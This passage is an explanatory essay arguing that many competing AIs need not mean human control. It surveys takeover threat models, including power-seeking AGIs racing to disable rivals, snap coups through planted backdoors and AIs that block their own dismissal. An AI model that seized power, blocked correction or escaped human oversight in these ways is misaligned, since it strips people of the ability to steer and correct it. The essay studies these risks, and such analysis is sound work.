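# Why a World of Many Competing AIs Need Not Be One That Humans Control

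## How many powerful AIs there are, and who controls them: two separate questions

A world can have many powerful artificial intelligences (AIs) without humans being in control. A multipolar future has several or many powerful AIs, none of which dominates the rest. A unipolar future is shaped by one dominant AI, or by one group of people that controls it. Much of the worry about advanced AI has centred on the unipolar case, in which a single system outgrows its rivals, escapes correction and decides everything from then on. Many companies and several states are building AI, and if none of their systems pulls far ahead, no single machine will rule the world. People who find this reassuring often also conclude that humans will remain in charge, but that does not follow from there being many AIs.

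The vocabulary comes largely from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. His *What is a Singleton?* (2005) describes a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. This agency can prevent any threat to its supremacy, internal or external, and controls the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. A singleton need not be an AI. Bostrom's examples include a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship and a friendly superintelligent machine. A singleton can also contain many independent agents with their own goals, as a liberal democracy does.

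Bostrom thought that singletons could be good, bad or neutral. A good one could end arms races and other contests that no single participant can stop. A bad one would ruin all of civilisation, since there would be no other state to overtake it, take in its emigrants or set a better example.

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) applied these ideas to AI at length and included a chapter on multipolar scenarios. In this literature, the usual route to a singleton is a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in technology and other resources that is large enough for its holder to take over the world. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes how the holder could use that lead to stop all other AI programmes by force and so make its dominance permanent.

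*Multipolar Scenarios*, an entry by Raemon and Dakara on a forum for AI safety researchers, defines a multipolar scenario as one where no single AI or agent takes over the world. The definition does not mention people. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, two philosophers who call the choice between unipolar and multipolar futures the polarity problem, define a multipolar outcome as one in which several superintelligences shape the future by cooperating or fighting. They expect that such systems, if they act on their own to gain and keep power, will be more or less the only ones shaping the future. They also argue that humans would tend to be safer with many such systems than with one, but this does not follow from the definition alone.

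### What "safe" can mean

A person who calls a multipolar world safe may mean that humans survive in it, live well in it, or can still steer it. "Human control" refers to the last of these, people's effective ability to set and correct the direction of their society. Disempowerment is the loss of that ability, whether sudden or gradual.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, distinguish human extinction, irreversible collapse of civilisation and permanent disempowerment, and note that people could be permanently disempowered while alive and materially prosperous. Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, distinguishes two kinds of disempowerment. Incapacitation is the loss of people's power to build a decent daily life, with food, shelter and friends. Disenfranchisement is humanity's loss of influence over the decisions that shape civilisation. Bales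 adds domination, in which AIs hold illegitimate power to make people do what they would not otherwise do.

Humans must survive to have control, but they could survive and live comfortably without it. People who govern themselves may still be poor or choose badly.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals "that are not a foregone conclusion" and to achieve them reliably. By this definition, people can be comfortable without being in control. Humanity wants the sun to rise, and it does, but nobody would say that humanity controls the sunrise. Similarly, if AIs fed and housed people regardless of what those people decided, the people would get what they wanted without controlling it. If the AIs began to do something else, the people would have no way to change it back.

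Humans can delegate decisions to AIs without losing control. As Sienicki and Sienicki point out, humans may keep effective decision rights, the option of replacing a system, and institutions able to revise the whole arrangement. For example, a government that lets an AI run the railways still controls them as long as it can dismiss the AI. It loses that control if it can no longer dismiss the AI, either because nobody else knows how to run the trains or because the AI can block the order.

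Some writers doubt that losing control would be so bad. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* defends handing decisions to aligned AI, meaning AI whose goals match those of the people it affects or serves. It argues that humans are selfish, closed-minded and often incompetent, and that such an AI might handle hard problems much better, possibly even increasing people's effective control of their situation. This may be right. If people can reverse the handover, they have delegated decisions and kept what matters for control, but otherwise they have given up control for the prospect of good treatment. That exchange might be a good one, but a forecast that people will live well does not establish that they will be in control.

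### Which humans

"Humans in control" may mean most people or very few. Bales counts both democratic consultation and a single dictator's whims as human influence over civilisation, because people rather than AIs play the central part in both. Bales also notes that a group of humans could use AI to seize power, disempowering everyone else.

*Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) presents a dilemma about artificial general intelligence (AGI), here meaning AI that can do all the work humans do. An AGI with its own goals might take power from everyone. Solving alignment would still leave open whose goals the AGI serves. A fully aligned AGI would pursue the goals of whichever humans it was aligned with, however thoughtless or malicious, and would give those humans an unprecedented concentration of power.

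When someone makes a claim about control, Chin and colleagues recommend asking who has it and at what level. A company may have full control of its AI products while the citizens of the country where it operates are losing control of their government, a difference that is lost if we say only that "humans" are in control.

### One AI or many, with humans in control or without

There can be one dominant AI or several, with or without human control, which makes four combinations. In the table, "humans in control" means only that at least some people can steer.

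| | Humans in control | Humans not in control |
|---|---|---|
| One dominant AI | A state builds the leading AI in secret, uses it to hold back every rival, and continues to direct it. | An AI runs society under strict rules. Most people approve, but they could not change the rules if they stopped approving. |
| Many AIs, none dominant | Rival firms run AIs of similar strength. Voters, courts and regulators can have any of them altered or switched off. | Firms run by AIs trade mainly with one another. None rules the rest, and no public body can redirect them. |

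The secret state project resembles a story in *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity*, in which a state with nuclear weapons reaches superintelligence first. The outcome is unipolar and humans are firmly in charge, though possibly only a few hundred of them. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* warns of "snap coups" that could shrink this group further. In a snap coup, whoever controls the system subverts the political and military authorities above them, for example through a backdoor planted by an engineer. Power would then pass from a government to a handful of people, or to one person, but there would still be only one dominant AI.

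*AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) summarises twelve possible futures from Max Tegmark's book *Life 3.0*. In "benevolent dictator", everybody knows that an AI runs society and enforces strict rules, and most people regard this as a good thing. If they also cannot remove the AI, they have lost control, even if they think they live well. It is harder to judge whether humans have control in "libertarian utopia", where humans, cyborgs, uploads (human minds copied into computers) and superintelligences live together in peace thanks to property rights. This world has many powerful minds, but we cannot tell from their number whether its humans can steer it. That depends on how much property rights can do for people who are weaker and slower than their neighbours.

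The AI researcher Andrew Critch describes similar AI-run firms in more detail in his Production Web scenario, in which catastrophe occurs without any dominant AI.

The two questions are logically independent, because any answer to one is compatible with any answer to the other. Having many AIs could still make human control more or less likely, just as having many newspapers may affect whether a government tells the truth. Anyone who relies on such an effect has to explain the mechanism that produces it.

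### The conflation as an argument

To treat "no single AI dominates" as if it meant or implied "humans remain in control" is a conflation. Written out, the reasoning goes like this:

1. If a single AI comes to dominate the world, humans lose control.
2. No single AI will come to dominate the world.
3. Therefore humans keep control.

The conclusion does not follow, because "if A, then B" and "not A" together imply nothing about B. Logicians call this mistake denying the antecedent. A country without a dictator may be a democracy, but it may also be under a junta or a foreign army, or have no government. The argument would be valid if its first line were that humans lose control *only* if a single AI dominates. That is a much stronger claim, and evidence about the dangers of a dominant AI does not support it. The original first line is also too sweeping, because in the case of the secret state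 project an AI dominates and some humans keep control.

Domination by one AI is one way of losing control, and ruling it out removes that way and no other. Probabilities make the size of the gain clearer. Let D stand for the event that one AI dominates and L for the event that humans lose control. Then

P(L) = P(D) × P(L given D) + P(not D) × P(L given not D).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of a dominant AI is 40%, and that humans would lose control in 90% of worlds with one and 30% of worlds without one. The total risk is 0.36 + 0.18, or 54%. A policy that made a dominant AI impossible and changed nothing else would reduce the risk to 30%. That large improvement is the real case for multipolarity, though the remaining risk is still high. Now suppose that humans would lose control in 95% of worlds without a dominant AI. The total risk would be 93%, and the same policy would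 raise it to 95%. Whether preventing domination helps therefore depends on the chance of losing control in a multipolar world, which the three-line argument doesn't estimate.

Chin and colleagues argue that humans can lose control without any AI gaining it, simply because AI makes the world too disorderly for human institutions to manage. AI-generated fake evidence can swamp a court, and fake submissions can swamp a research journal. The court then does its work less reliably, even though no AI has taken it over. The argument that many competing AIs would leave humans in control may appeal partly because people picture control as a fixed quantity, so that whatever no AI has seized must still be in human hands. Humans could also lose control if several AIs divided it among themselves, each too weak to rule the others and all of them beyond human correction.

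The same caution applies to pessimists, since a multipolar world does not have to end badly. Bales observes that even if AIs might seize vast power, it does not follow that humans would be disempowered, and that this second step has received comparatively little attention. In Bales's analysis, the most radical forms of disempowerment require extremely strong forms of AI power, and the case for expecting those is speculative.

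### Premises that would close the gap

A bridging premise is an extra claim that would make the step from "multipolar" to "safe" valid. Four of them do most of the work in practice, usually without anybody stating them:

- Rival AIs restrain one another, and humans benefit from the restraint. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suggest that some of the AIs in a large population would be aligned and would act as humanity's advocates, and that humans could have influence as members of coalitions, as small states do. They also warn that AIs in persistent conflict could make humanity a civilian casualty.
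- AIs, or the people who own them, go on needing human labour. Workers whom others need have leverage, because they can withhold their work.
- Governments still answer to their citizens. If they do, voters can tax the owners of AI, regulate its use or order systems shut down, however many there are.
- Property and law protect people who do not work. People could then live on what they own, or on what the law grants them, after their labour has lost its market value.

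Each premise has to be true in a world of many powerful AIs, which may differ a good deal from the present one, and it has to provide the kind of safety the speaker has in mind. The property premise could meet the first requirement without meeting the second. *Superintelligence 17*, a reading-group summary of part of Bostrom's chapter on multipolar scenarios, describes what would probably follow if cheap machine substitutes for human workers arrived quickly, with little regulation and strong property rights. Capital, including the AIs themselves, would earn all the income. Humans who owned some of it would become very rich, and the others might get a small share through charity or redistribution. The owners, at least, would live well, but it doesn't follow that they or anyone else could change the direction of a society in which machines did all the work.

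People who accept the same facts about automation disagree about the labour premise. In Bostrom's analysis in that summary, human pay falls to around the price of the machine substitute, perhaps below what a human needs to survive. The summary also quotes the economist Tyler Cowen, who thinks smart machines will always complement some kind of human work, such as that of a doctor who serves mainly as friend, persuader and motivational coach. If Cowen is right, many people will keep some leverage, although a coach to the wealthy may have less than a striking miner once had.

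The cases that can test these premises include economic models of wages and bargaining, an imagined economy of copied minds, and the history of states that depend on oil revenue. The premises should be tested together as well as separately, because they depend on one another. Property protects its owners only while courts and police enforce it, so the property premise depends partly on the one about government. Governments, in turn, may listen to citizens partly because they need citizens' work. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* quotes the researcher Jan Kulveit and colleagues, who expect humans to lose influence as more competitive machines replace them in almost every social function, without any coordinated bid for power by the AIs. On that account, the labour premise would fail first and weaken the others.

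## Who infers human control from the absence of a dominant AI

Few authors write out the whole argument that humans will keep control if no single AI dominates. Most who seem to rely on it claim something weaker, such as that many AIs would be safer than one. Others assume from the start that people will be able to direct the AIs they use.

### Optimists and sceptics

Ramez Naam, a computer scientist and science fiction author, published an essay in July 2026 that contrasts two visions of a safe future with powerful AI, which he calls Singleton and Plural. In Singleton, trustworthy people happen to be the first to build an ultra-powerful AI, and everyone's safety depends on how well they designed it. (Bostrom's singleton is broader, since it can also be a state or a coalition.) In Plural, almost everyone has access to powerful AIs, and safety comes from "the empowerment of billions", the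 resilience of decentralised systems, and checks and balances.

Naam argues from history that plural societies have lasted and have done the most for people's welfare and freedom, while some of the worst catastrophes of the last century came from one person, government or group having too much power. He expects accidents and malicious use in a plural world, but says the printing press and the internet also did damage and still improved life overall. He thinks fear of runaway AI rests largely on thought experiments, so the burden of proof is on those who would give up plurality to prevent runaway AI.

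Here Naam claims that one world would be safer than another, without promising that humans would stay in control of the safer one. But his description of that world assumes a good deal of human control. In his historical examples, everyone who might hold too much power is human, and in the plural future people have AIs that empower them. A world of many AIs that nobody can direct fits neither vision. A reader replied below the essay that diversity is not automatically good, and asked Naam to picture a "wonderful diversity of nuclear, biological, and chemical weapons". That comparison is about what people might do with AI, so it also assumes that the AIs will do what their users want.

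The interviewers from a publication called Superalignment infer human control from competition among AIs in their introduction to an interview with Naam, which he republished as *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer*. They describe the safest future as a mesh of competing intelligences "checking and balancing each other so humans remain in control". They support this by comparing AI to living ecosystems, which owe their durability to diversity and competition. But the comparison doesn't show that humans would remain in control, because an ecosystem can last for a very long time without any of its species steering it.

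Naam's own answers in *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer* (2026) are more modest. He argues that broad access gives defenders the tools to secure their own sites, and that several competing companies are less risky than one laboratory. He would also like people to use AIs to check each other's AIs, which could work for as long as people can tell whether the checkers are honest. Asked what would change his mind, he named a world in which "an AI model by itself could pose a material extinction risk". That test covers only extinction caused by a single model, so it would not prompt him to reconsider if people gradually lost control to thousands of models, none of them dangerous alone.

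OpenAI made a similar case for wide distribution when its founders announced it in December 2015. The announcement called for AI to be "an extension of individual human wills" and "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015) reproduced the announcement, and MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) quoted the same wording. The version now on the company's website (OpenAI, 2015) omits "safely". The founders wanted AI to carry out what individuals want, and they wanted many individuals to have it. If both happened, a great many people would have some control, but distributing AI widely does not make it carry out what individuals want.

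*Should AI Be Open?* (Alexander, 2015) quotes an interview with the journalist Steven Levy in which Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's two co-chairs, treated having many AIs and tying AI to individual human will as separate goals. He called the first probably good and the second "also good". Sam Altman, the other co-chair, relied more on the number of AIs. He said that most humans are good and together contain the bad ones, and that "many, many AIs" would likewise stop the occasional bad actor. But if a single AI a billion times more powerful than everything else went wrong or fell into the wrong hands, he said, nothing could counteract it.

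Altman's argument depends on an assumption about the AIs' motives, because a human population restrains its criminals only if most of its members want to. Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, objected that both founders talked about who would "use" a superhuman intelligence as if it were a microwave. He asked whether people could use AIs powerful enough to be frightening at all. If not, giving everyone an AI would mean giving them something they could not direct.

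People's wish to share AI widely may also depend on how much they expect it to do. In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, describes two schools of thought. One expects AI to be as important as the industrial revolution but not yet to replace everything humans do, and wants all of humanity to share in it. The other thinks AI able to destroy the world may be less than three years away, and is alarmed that anyone is building it. Members of the first school have reason to expect people to keep some leverage because others will still need their work, but this would be equally true if one company supplied all the AI.

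Economists have objected to the other half of the argument, the danger from a single AI. Robin Hanson argues that the usual story of doom requires one system to outgrow all its rivals while its owners fail to notice, and that economic competition does not normally work like that. If he is right, a dominant AI is less likely, but the chance of losing control in a world without one is unchanged. Hanson addresses that chance separately, arguing that people already keep large organisations roughly in line with their wishes, although such organisations can do far more than any individual. The comparison has some force, but today's organisations consist of people, who can refuse an order, leak it or resign, and a firm staffed by AIs might lack that safeguard.

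An economist can also reject the idea of a single AI without finding a world of many AIs reassuring. According to *Moltbook and the pluralist turn in AI governance*, Tyler Cowen called *Distributional AGI Safety*, by Nenad Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind, "some of the most important work of our time". Tomašev and colleagues observe that almost all alignment research assumes AGI will arrive as a monolithic system. They think the market favours many cheaper, specialised agents that work together, because the largest models are expensive and do more than most tasks require. As their title suggests, they regard this patchwork of agents as a safety problem of its own.

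Understanding AI's *Predictions of AI doom are too much like Hollywood movie plots* makes a related complaint about doom stories, observing that films have fewer characters than real history and that the fate of the real world rarely depends on a few decisions by one of them. This is a fair reason to distrust a detailed forecast about one machine, but it does little to show how humans would fare in a world with many AIs.

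### Worried writers

Some people who fear AI also tie the loss of control to a single system. Alexander pictured AI development as a race in which the first AI to arrive determines humanity's future. Dr Good tests her AI for as long as safety requires, while Dr Amoral does not bother. If Dr Good finishes first, her AI protects human values, but if Dr Amoral does, humanity probably has no future.

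Alexander also thought that if AI improved slowly, there would probably be many AIs of roughly equal ability. People could keep adjusting these systems until they worked well with us, and the remaining worry would be who controlled them. This comes close to inferring human control from the absence of a dominant AI, even though Alexander is one of the people most worried about AI. Slow progress does make many comparable AIs more likely, and it gives people time to adjust them. But people also need to know how to make the adjustments, and a company that pauses to make them may lose its customers to one that doesn't. Alexander himself saw that competition could make things worse, because if Dr Good publishes her designs, the most careless person in the world can decide how fast to go.

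Musk has never treated having many AIs as a sufficient remedy. Inverse reported in 2016 that he saw OpenAI's work as one part of the answer and a link between AI and the human brain as the other. He still expects superintelligence to leave humans "like pet Labradors", according to Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, but he continues to back technology that would amplify the brain. On that view, people need to become more capable themselves, however many AIs there are.

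*Multipolar AI is Underrated*, by a writer at the Foresight Institute, which funds work on decentralised AI, also makes a case for decentralisation without inferring that humans would stay in control. It warns that central control could fix one group's values in place, attract ruthless people to the top, create a single point of failure and lead rivals who fear a takeover to strike first. It also lists dangers of a multipolar world, including the spread of AI-designed biological weapons and constant attempts by individual AIs to seize power. The essay argues only that multipolar futures deserve more attention than they get.

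The essay's practical proposals show how much work remains once there are many AIs. In one, an AI runs in encrypted form and makes only encrypted predictions. A human holds the key and decides whether to decrypt a single prediction or unlock the whole model. The author admits that the encryption is not yet ready for large AI operations. If it were, the key would give its holder a kind of control that works equally well whether the AI has many rivals or dominates them.

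Other pessimists' arguments do not depend on a single dominant system. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, in an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, imagined between one and five companies, each running a million copies of its one to three smartest models. That makes at most fifteen distinct minds, and Kokotajlo speaks of about ten, which would "get to decide almost everything". He adds that nobody at present chooses the values of those minds, because nobody has solved alignment.

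His example also shows that the number of AIs depends on what one counts. Copies of the same model share the same goals and faults, so fifteen million running copies may count as only a dozen or so parties for the purpose of checks and balances, or fewer if the companies trained their models in similar ways.

### Why the inference appeals

Some people who reject the inference have tried to explain its appeal. One, writing on the online forum LessWrong, attributes it to survivorship bias, the mistake of judging a whole class of things by the examples that lasted. Ecosystems and markets that have lasted a long time have usually reached some kind of balance, with a niche for each participant. Since those are the systems we see around us, we expect a new system with many participants to settle down and have room for everyone too. The failures are harder to see. Lake Victoria has lost hundreds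 of species of cichlid fish, Guam has lost most of its forest birds, and most start-ups fail.

This explains a mistaken expectation, but it doesn't show that a world of many AIs would be unstable. Some systems do settle into a stable balance, and people can design rules to help them. But stability would not be enough to give humans control. A lasting balance among AIs might leave humans secure, like animals in a nature reserve, but with no say in where the boundaries are set.

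Another contributor to the forum thinks the mistake comes from overlooking a difference between people and machines. Cooperation has mostly worked for humans because each of us can do so little alone. A would-be tyrant needs soldiers, clerks and farmers, all of whom can refuse. An AGI might not need partners, because it could add computing power, copy itself and operate as many robot bodies as it could obtain. If destroying things is also easier than protecting them, whoever strikes first has an advantage. An AI or the person it obeys would then have a reason to strike before a rival does if they care about the distant future, unless some new form of mutually assured destruction prevents this.

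The argument undermines the analogy with human society, where checks and balances work because nobody can govern alone. It depends on how far an AI can expand without suppliers of chips and electricity, and on whether attack is easier than defence, both of which remain uncertain. It is also partly an argument that a world of many competing AIs would not last, since a successful first strike might leave one AI in charge. But humans could lose control even if that never happened, because AIs that needed one another as much as people do now might cooperate well for centuries without needing humans.

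### Giving up on a multipolar world too early

Pessimists can make the opposite mistake and treat a multipolar world as lost by definition. The presence of some unaligned AIs does not entail that humans will lose control, just as a city can have criminals without being run by them. The pessimists' reasoning often starts from the fact that nobody could make sure that every AI in such a world was aligned. Even AIs that began with good intentions would compete with others that put no resources into helping humans, and those others might grow faster. This can lead pessimists to conclude that only a well-designed singleton could save us.

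In a multipolar world, developers can try again, which is a large advantage. When many AIs appear over time, people can learn from the faults of the first and build better ones. But if the first powerful AI ends up in complete control, its makers must align it correctly on the first attempt. Alignment researchers in 2015, for example, could hardly have designed a method for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, because almost nobody expected AI to take that form. Developers instead used trial and error on earlier models to find methods that worked fairly well.

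Repeated attempts help only while people can still withdraw a system that turns out badly. They are therefore a good reason for hope about the early years of a multipolar world, but a weaker one about a later period in which firms and governments cannot function without the AIs they would need to replace.

Companies also have less reason to race and cut corners on safety if reaching AGI six months after a competitor would lose them only some sales, rather than leave that competitor ruling the world. How much this helps depends on what the companies believe, because a company that expects the winner to take everything will race even if it is wrong. Ordinary commercial pressure would also remain.

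Many AIs could also restrain a single rogue AI, if attack is not much easier than defence and enough of the others are aligned. Societies already restrain criminals under roughly these conditions. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein develop this idea into a fuller argument for multipolar safety.

Whether any of these advantages would be available depends on how quickly AI improves compared with the gap between competitors. Suppose that two developers follow the same path at the same steady speed, one of them a few months ahead. The ratio of their capabilities is then

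2^(lead ÷ doubling time).

If capabilities double every four months, a leader three months ahead is about 1.7 times as capable as its rival, which is probably not enough to take over the world. If capabilities doubled every week, the same lead would make it about 8,000 times as capable. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows how much power a given ratio would confer, but the example shows why a close race tends to produce several powerful AIs unless self-improvement is very fast.

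Self-improvement seems to be speeding up. According to EconoTimes' *AI Leaders Debate Whether Humans Can Keep Control of Society's Future* (2026), Anthropic found in November 2026 that its new-model cycle was running at twice its historical rate. If this trend continued, it could turn a modest lead into a decisive one.

Safety measures may push the world towards multipolarity. Good computer security, for example, makes it harder for a misaligned AI to sabotage its rivals and take over, but it would also prevent an aligned AI from removing misaligned rivals. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how dangerous one thinks a multipolar world would be compared with one dominated by a single AI. Someone who considers multipolarity hopeless by definition cannot make that comparison.

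### The dispute of November 2026

In November 2026 the leaders of several AI companies argued in public about human control, and none of them made it depend on the number of AIs. Mills reported that some employees of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, think humanity will hand authority to superintelligent systems, and in many cases should. Their reasoning resembles the case for self-driving cars, where insisting on a human driver seems irrational, or even unethical, once the machine would prevent more deaths. Mills also cited past remarks by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, about turning life-critical decisions over to AI, though Amodei had also said that people would want to stay in charge of many things even where they made worse decisions than AI. Anthropic replied that Amodei has often advocated human control and that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

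Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reported that Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, called a gradual handover a "terrible idea". Amodei answered that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will, and that AI should stay subject to "legitimate democratic processes". He thought the critics had confused letting AI govern society with letting it complete a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. Axios, which had published Mills's article, stood by it.

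Amodei's distinction is close to the one between giving up control and delegating a decision that one can take back. But delegated tasks add up, and a parliament might keep every legal power it has today while AIs run the banks, write the software and design the next AIs, until no member understands enough to give a useful order. The historian Yuval Noah Harari describes such a future in remarks that Castro quotes. His greatest fear is that within twenty years people "will just have no idea what is happening anymore" in finance, politics or science. Amodei concedes part of the point, saying that if AIs build their successors with too little human supervision, AI abilities could grow faster than people can control.

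Wang's main concern was similar. As EconoTimes summarises their positions, Altman treated control as a choice that people must make, while Wang doubted that people would still be able to steer systems that improved themselves without human help. These are different ways to lose control, and competition affects them differently. A government could refuse to hand over any control and still find its decisions ineffective. Companies that would all rather keep humans in charge may still remove them from one decision after another, because their competitors have done so and now work faster.

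Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI, thinks many people in the industry already expect machines to replace humans as the driving force of society. He described this belief in a Harvard lecture, which he adapted as the essay *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026), and urged his audience to reject it. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he explained that people share the belief because the outcome seems inevitable to them, whether or not they think it good. They expect AI to take over more and more of the running of companies and governing bodies. That could happen in thousands of separate organisations, each with its own AI.

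## The argument that rival AIs would keep one another in check

If thousands of organisations each run their own AI, those AIs might at least stop one another from taking over, which might make people safer. Naam hopes for something like this, but argues mainly from the history of human societies. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein argue about the AIs themselves in *The Polarity Problem*, a draft paper they wrote for a fellowship at the Center for AI Safety and posted online for comments. They do not seem to have published a later version.

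Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein use "AGI" more narrowly than usual, to mean a generally intelligent system that plans strategically, seeks power and improves itself whenever it can. They assume that any AGI that survives the early contest will eventually become superintelligent. They first ask whether humans would be safer with one such system or with many, and then how likely each outcome is.

### One AI with a 10% chance, or many with 10% aligned

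Suppose each new AGI has a 10% chance of sharing humanity's values. If one AGI defeats all the others, there is a 90% chance that it would not share those values, leaving people with no superintelligent advocate. If a large number of AGIs survive, about a tenth of them would share those values, so people would have some advocates. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein prefer the large population for this reason.

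The chance of having an advocate rises quickly with the number of AGIs. If each has a 10% chance of being aligned, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of twenty is aligned is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88%.

But aligned AGIs that advocate for humans can lose. With a single AGI, there is a 10% chance that it is aligned and holds all the power. With a large population, aligned AGIs almost certainly hold about a tenth of the power, which is the same share on average. If a single aligned AGI would certainly protect people and a single misaligned one certainly would not, then many AGIs are safer only if allies with a tenth of the power could protect humans more than 10% of the time. They probably could if defending people were easy, or if most of the other AGIs had no interest in harming humans. But if the majority decided everything, humans would be worse off with many AGIs, because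 the majority would almost never be aligned. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think humanity may survive if a "critical mass" of AGIs is aligned, but they do not estimate how large it would have to be.

The argument also requires the AGIs to differ from one another, but developers copy each other's methods. If everyone used the same training method and it had a 10% chance of working, there would be a 10% chance that all the AGIs were aligned and a 90% chance that none were. Having twenty AGIs would then be no safer than having one. More variety would help, but Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein point out that it might also make it harder to align all the AGIs with the same technique.

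The AGIs in the thought experiment are also aligned with humanity as a whole, but an AGI that served a single company or government might not advocate for anyone else.

The comparison of humans to small states in a coalition is meant for the case where most AGIs are misaligned. A small state usually has something to offer its allies, such as a vote, a harbour or a mineral deposit. Humans would need something that AGIs wanted and could not easily take. At first humans would have plenty to offer, since they own the power stations and chip factories. Later, their influence would depend on whether the AGIs respected that ownership and on whether the AGIs could build their own factories. Small states also have diplomats who can understand the treaties they sign, whereas humans might not be able to understand what superintelligences negotiate.

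The main reservation in the paper is war. A single AGI would have no equal to fight, but several might waste resources on a long war that none of them could win, and the war could kill people even if many of the AGIs were on humanity's side. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein concede that if such wars were likely enough, a one-time gamble on a single AGI could be safer. They do not estimate how likely wars would be, and they describe their preference for many AGIs as tentative.

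Even without a war, the argument gives more reason to expect humans to survive than to expect them to be in control. AIs that advocate for people can protect them without taking their instructions, as a guardian protects a small child.

### A race between attack and defence

Most of the paper is about how many AGIs would survive. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein reason that the first AGI would want to disable every potential rival before one could interfere with its plans, and that later AGIs would expect this and prepare defences. Their Lag-Attack-Defense model treats the contest as a race between two AGIs, using four lengths of time:

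- Takeoff time is how long an AGI needs, once it exists, to begin acting on its own and become able to attack or defend.
- Lag is how much later the second AGI begins its takeoff.
- Attack time is how long it takes to plan and carry out an attack after takeoff.
- Defence time is how long it takes to plan and carry out a defence after takeoff.

Counting from the moment the first AGI begins its takeoff, it can attack after

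takeoff time + attack time,

and the second AGI has its defence ready after

lag + takeoff time + defence time.

The model gives both AGIs the same takeoff time, so this cancels out. The outcome is unipolar if

attack time < lag + defence time.

Otherwise the defence is ready first, and both AGIs survive.

The speed of takeoff makes no difference in this model. Bostrom argued that a takeoff that starts slowly and then accelerates would widen the gap between competitors. In his example, a project that starts six months ahead reaches strong superintelligence three months before its rival begins to grow rapidly. The Lag-Attack-Defense model leaves this effect out because it assumes that a finished defence is perfect, however capable the attacker has become. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein acknowledge that an attacker's chance of success might depend on how much more capable it is than its rival,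 in which case the shape of takeoff would matter.

They give two numerical examples, in which each length of time is uncertain and varies around an average. The unit can be read as days.

| | Lag | Attack time | Defence time | Lag + defence time | Chance of a unipolar outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distant rival, quick attack | 60 | 6 | 3 | 63 | almost 100% |
| Close rival, slow attack | 15 | 30 | 3 | 18 | about 0.3% |

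With the distant rival, the attack is ready an average of 57 days before the defence. The uncertainty is only a few days, so the leader is practically certain to win. With the close rival, the defence is ready an average of 12 days before the attack, with a standard deviation of about 4.4 days, so the attack comes first only about three times in a thousand.

Between the examples, the lag became shorter and the attack became slower, and the second AGI needed both changes to survive. It would still lose to a 6-day attack if it were 15 days behind, and to a 30-day attack if it were 60 days behind. If the attack takes 30 days and the defence takes 3, the second AGI survives as long as it is less than 27 days behind.

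The model favours the attacker, because the second AGI has to make up its lag as well as build a defence. If either the lag or the defence time is longer than the attack time, a unipolar outcome is guaranteed. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein argue provisionally that each condition is fairly likely to hold, drawing partly on computer security. If an attacker and a defender each have time to find one flaw in the defender's software, they will probably find different ones, and the attacker will get in. The defender does better when both sides can invest a great deal, because it can then find and repair nearly all the flaws. But on these estimates, a contest between two AGIs would probably end with only one, which Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein consider the more dangerous outcome.

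A leader able to attack might still decide against it. If p is its chance of success, and U is the value it places on each result, attacking is worthwhile when

p × U(success) + (1 − p) × U(failure) > U(no attack).

Suppose, for illustration, that a successful attack is worth 100 to the leader, a failed attack is worth 0, and leaving its rival alone is worth 10. The leader should then attack if its chance of success is above 10%. If retaliation lowered the value of a failed attack to −90, the leader would need a chance of about 53%. So a multipolar outcome becomes more likely if other AGIs can punish a failed attack, for example by refusing to trade. It also becomes more likely when there are many rivals, since an attacker must beat all of them to end up alone. An AGI that does not know whether it is ahead also has more reason to spend its time on defence.

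An attack in the model disables an AGI, and the model predicts only whether one or several AGIs survive. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein say that it doesn't suit a conflict between AGIs and humans, partly because humans have no takeoff or lag, and partly because disempowering humanity would be more like fighting a conventional war than breaking into a computer. If twenty AGIs were all defended well enough to survive, the model's prediction would be the same whether humans directed them or had no influence over them.

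In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes the danger as nearly all humans permanently losing power, whether to one AI or to many. He notes that chimpanzees are disempowered even though no single human or human institution rules the world. Beren Millidge's *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026) likewise treats whether AGIs reach a fairly stable balance as a separate question from whether humanity and its values survive, which may depend on how well alignment has gone.

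Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein doubt that adding more AGI projects would make humanity safer overall. More projects would mean shorter lags, but would also make it harder for people to agree never to build power-seeking AGIs, or to detect and disable any that somebody did build. They are more confident about tools that automatically find and repair software flaws. These would help AGIs defend themselves against one another, and people could use the same tools against a misaligned AGI.

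### Agreements that leave humans out

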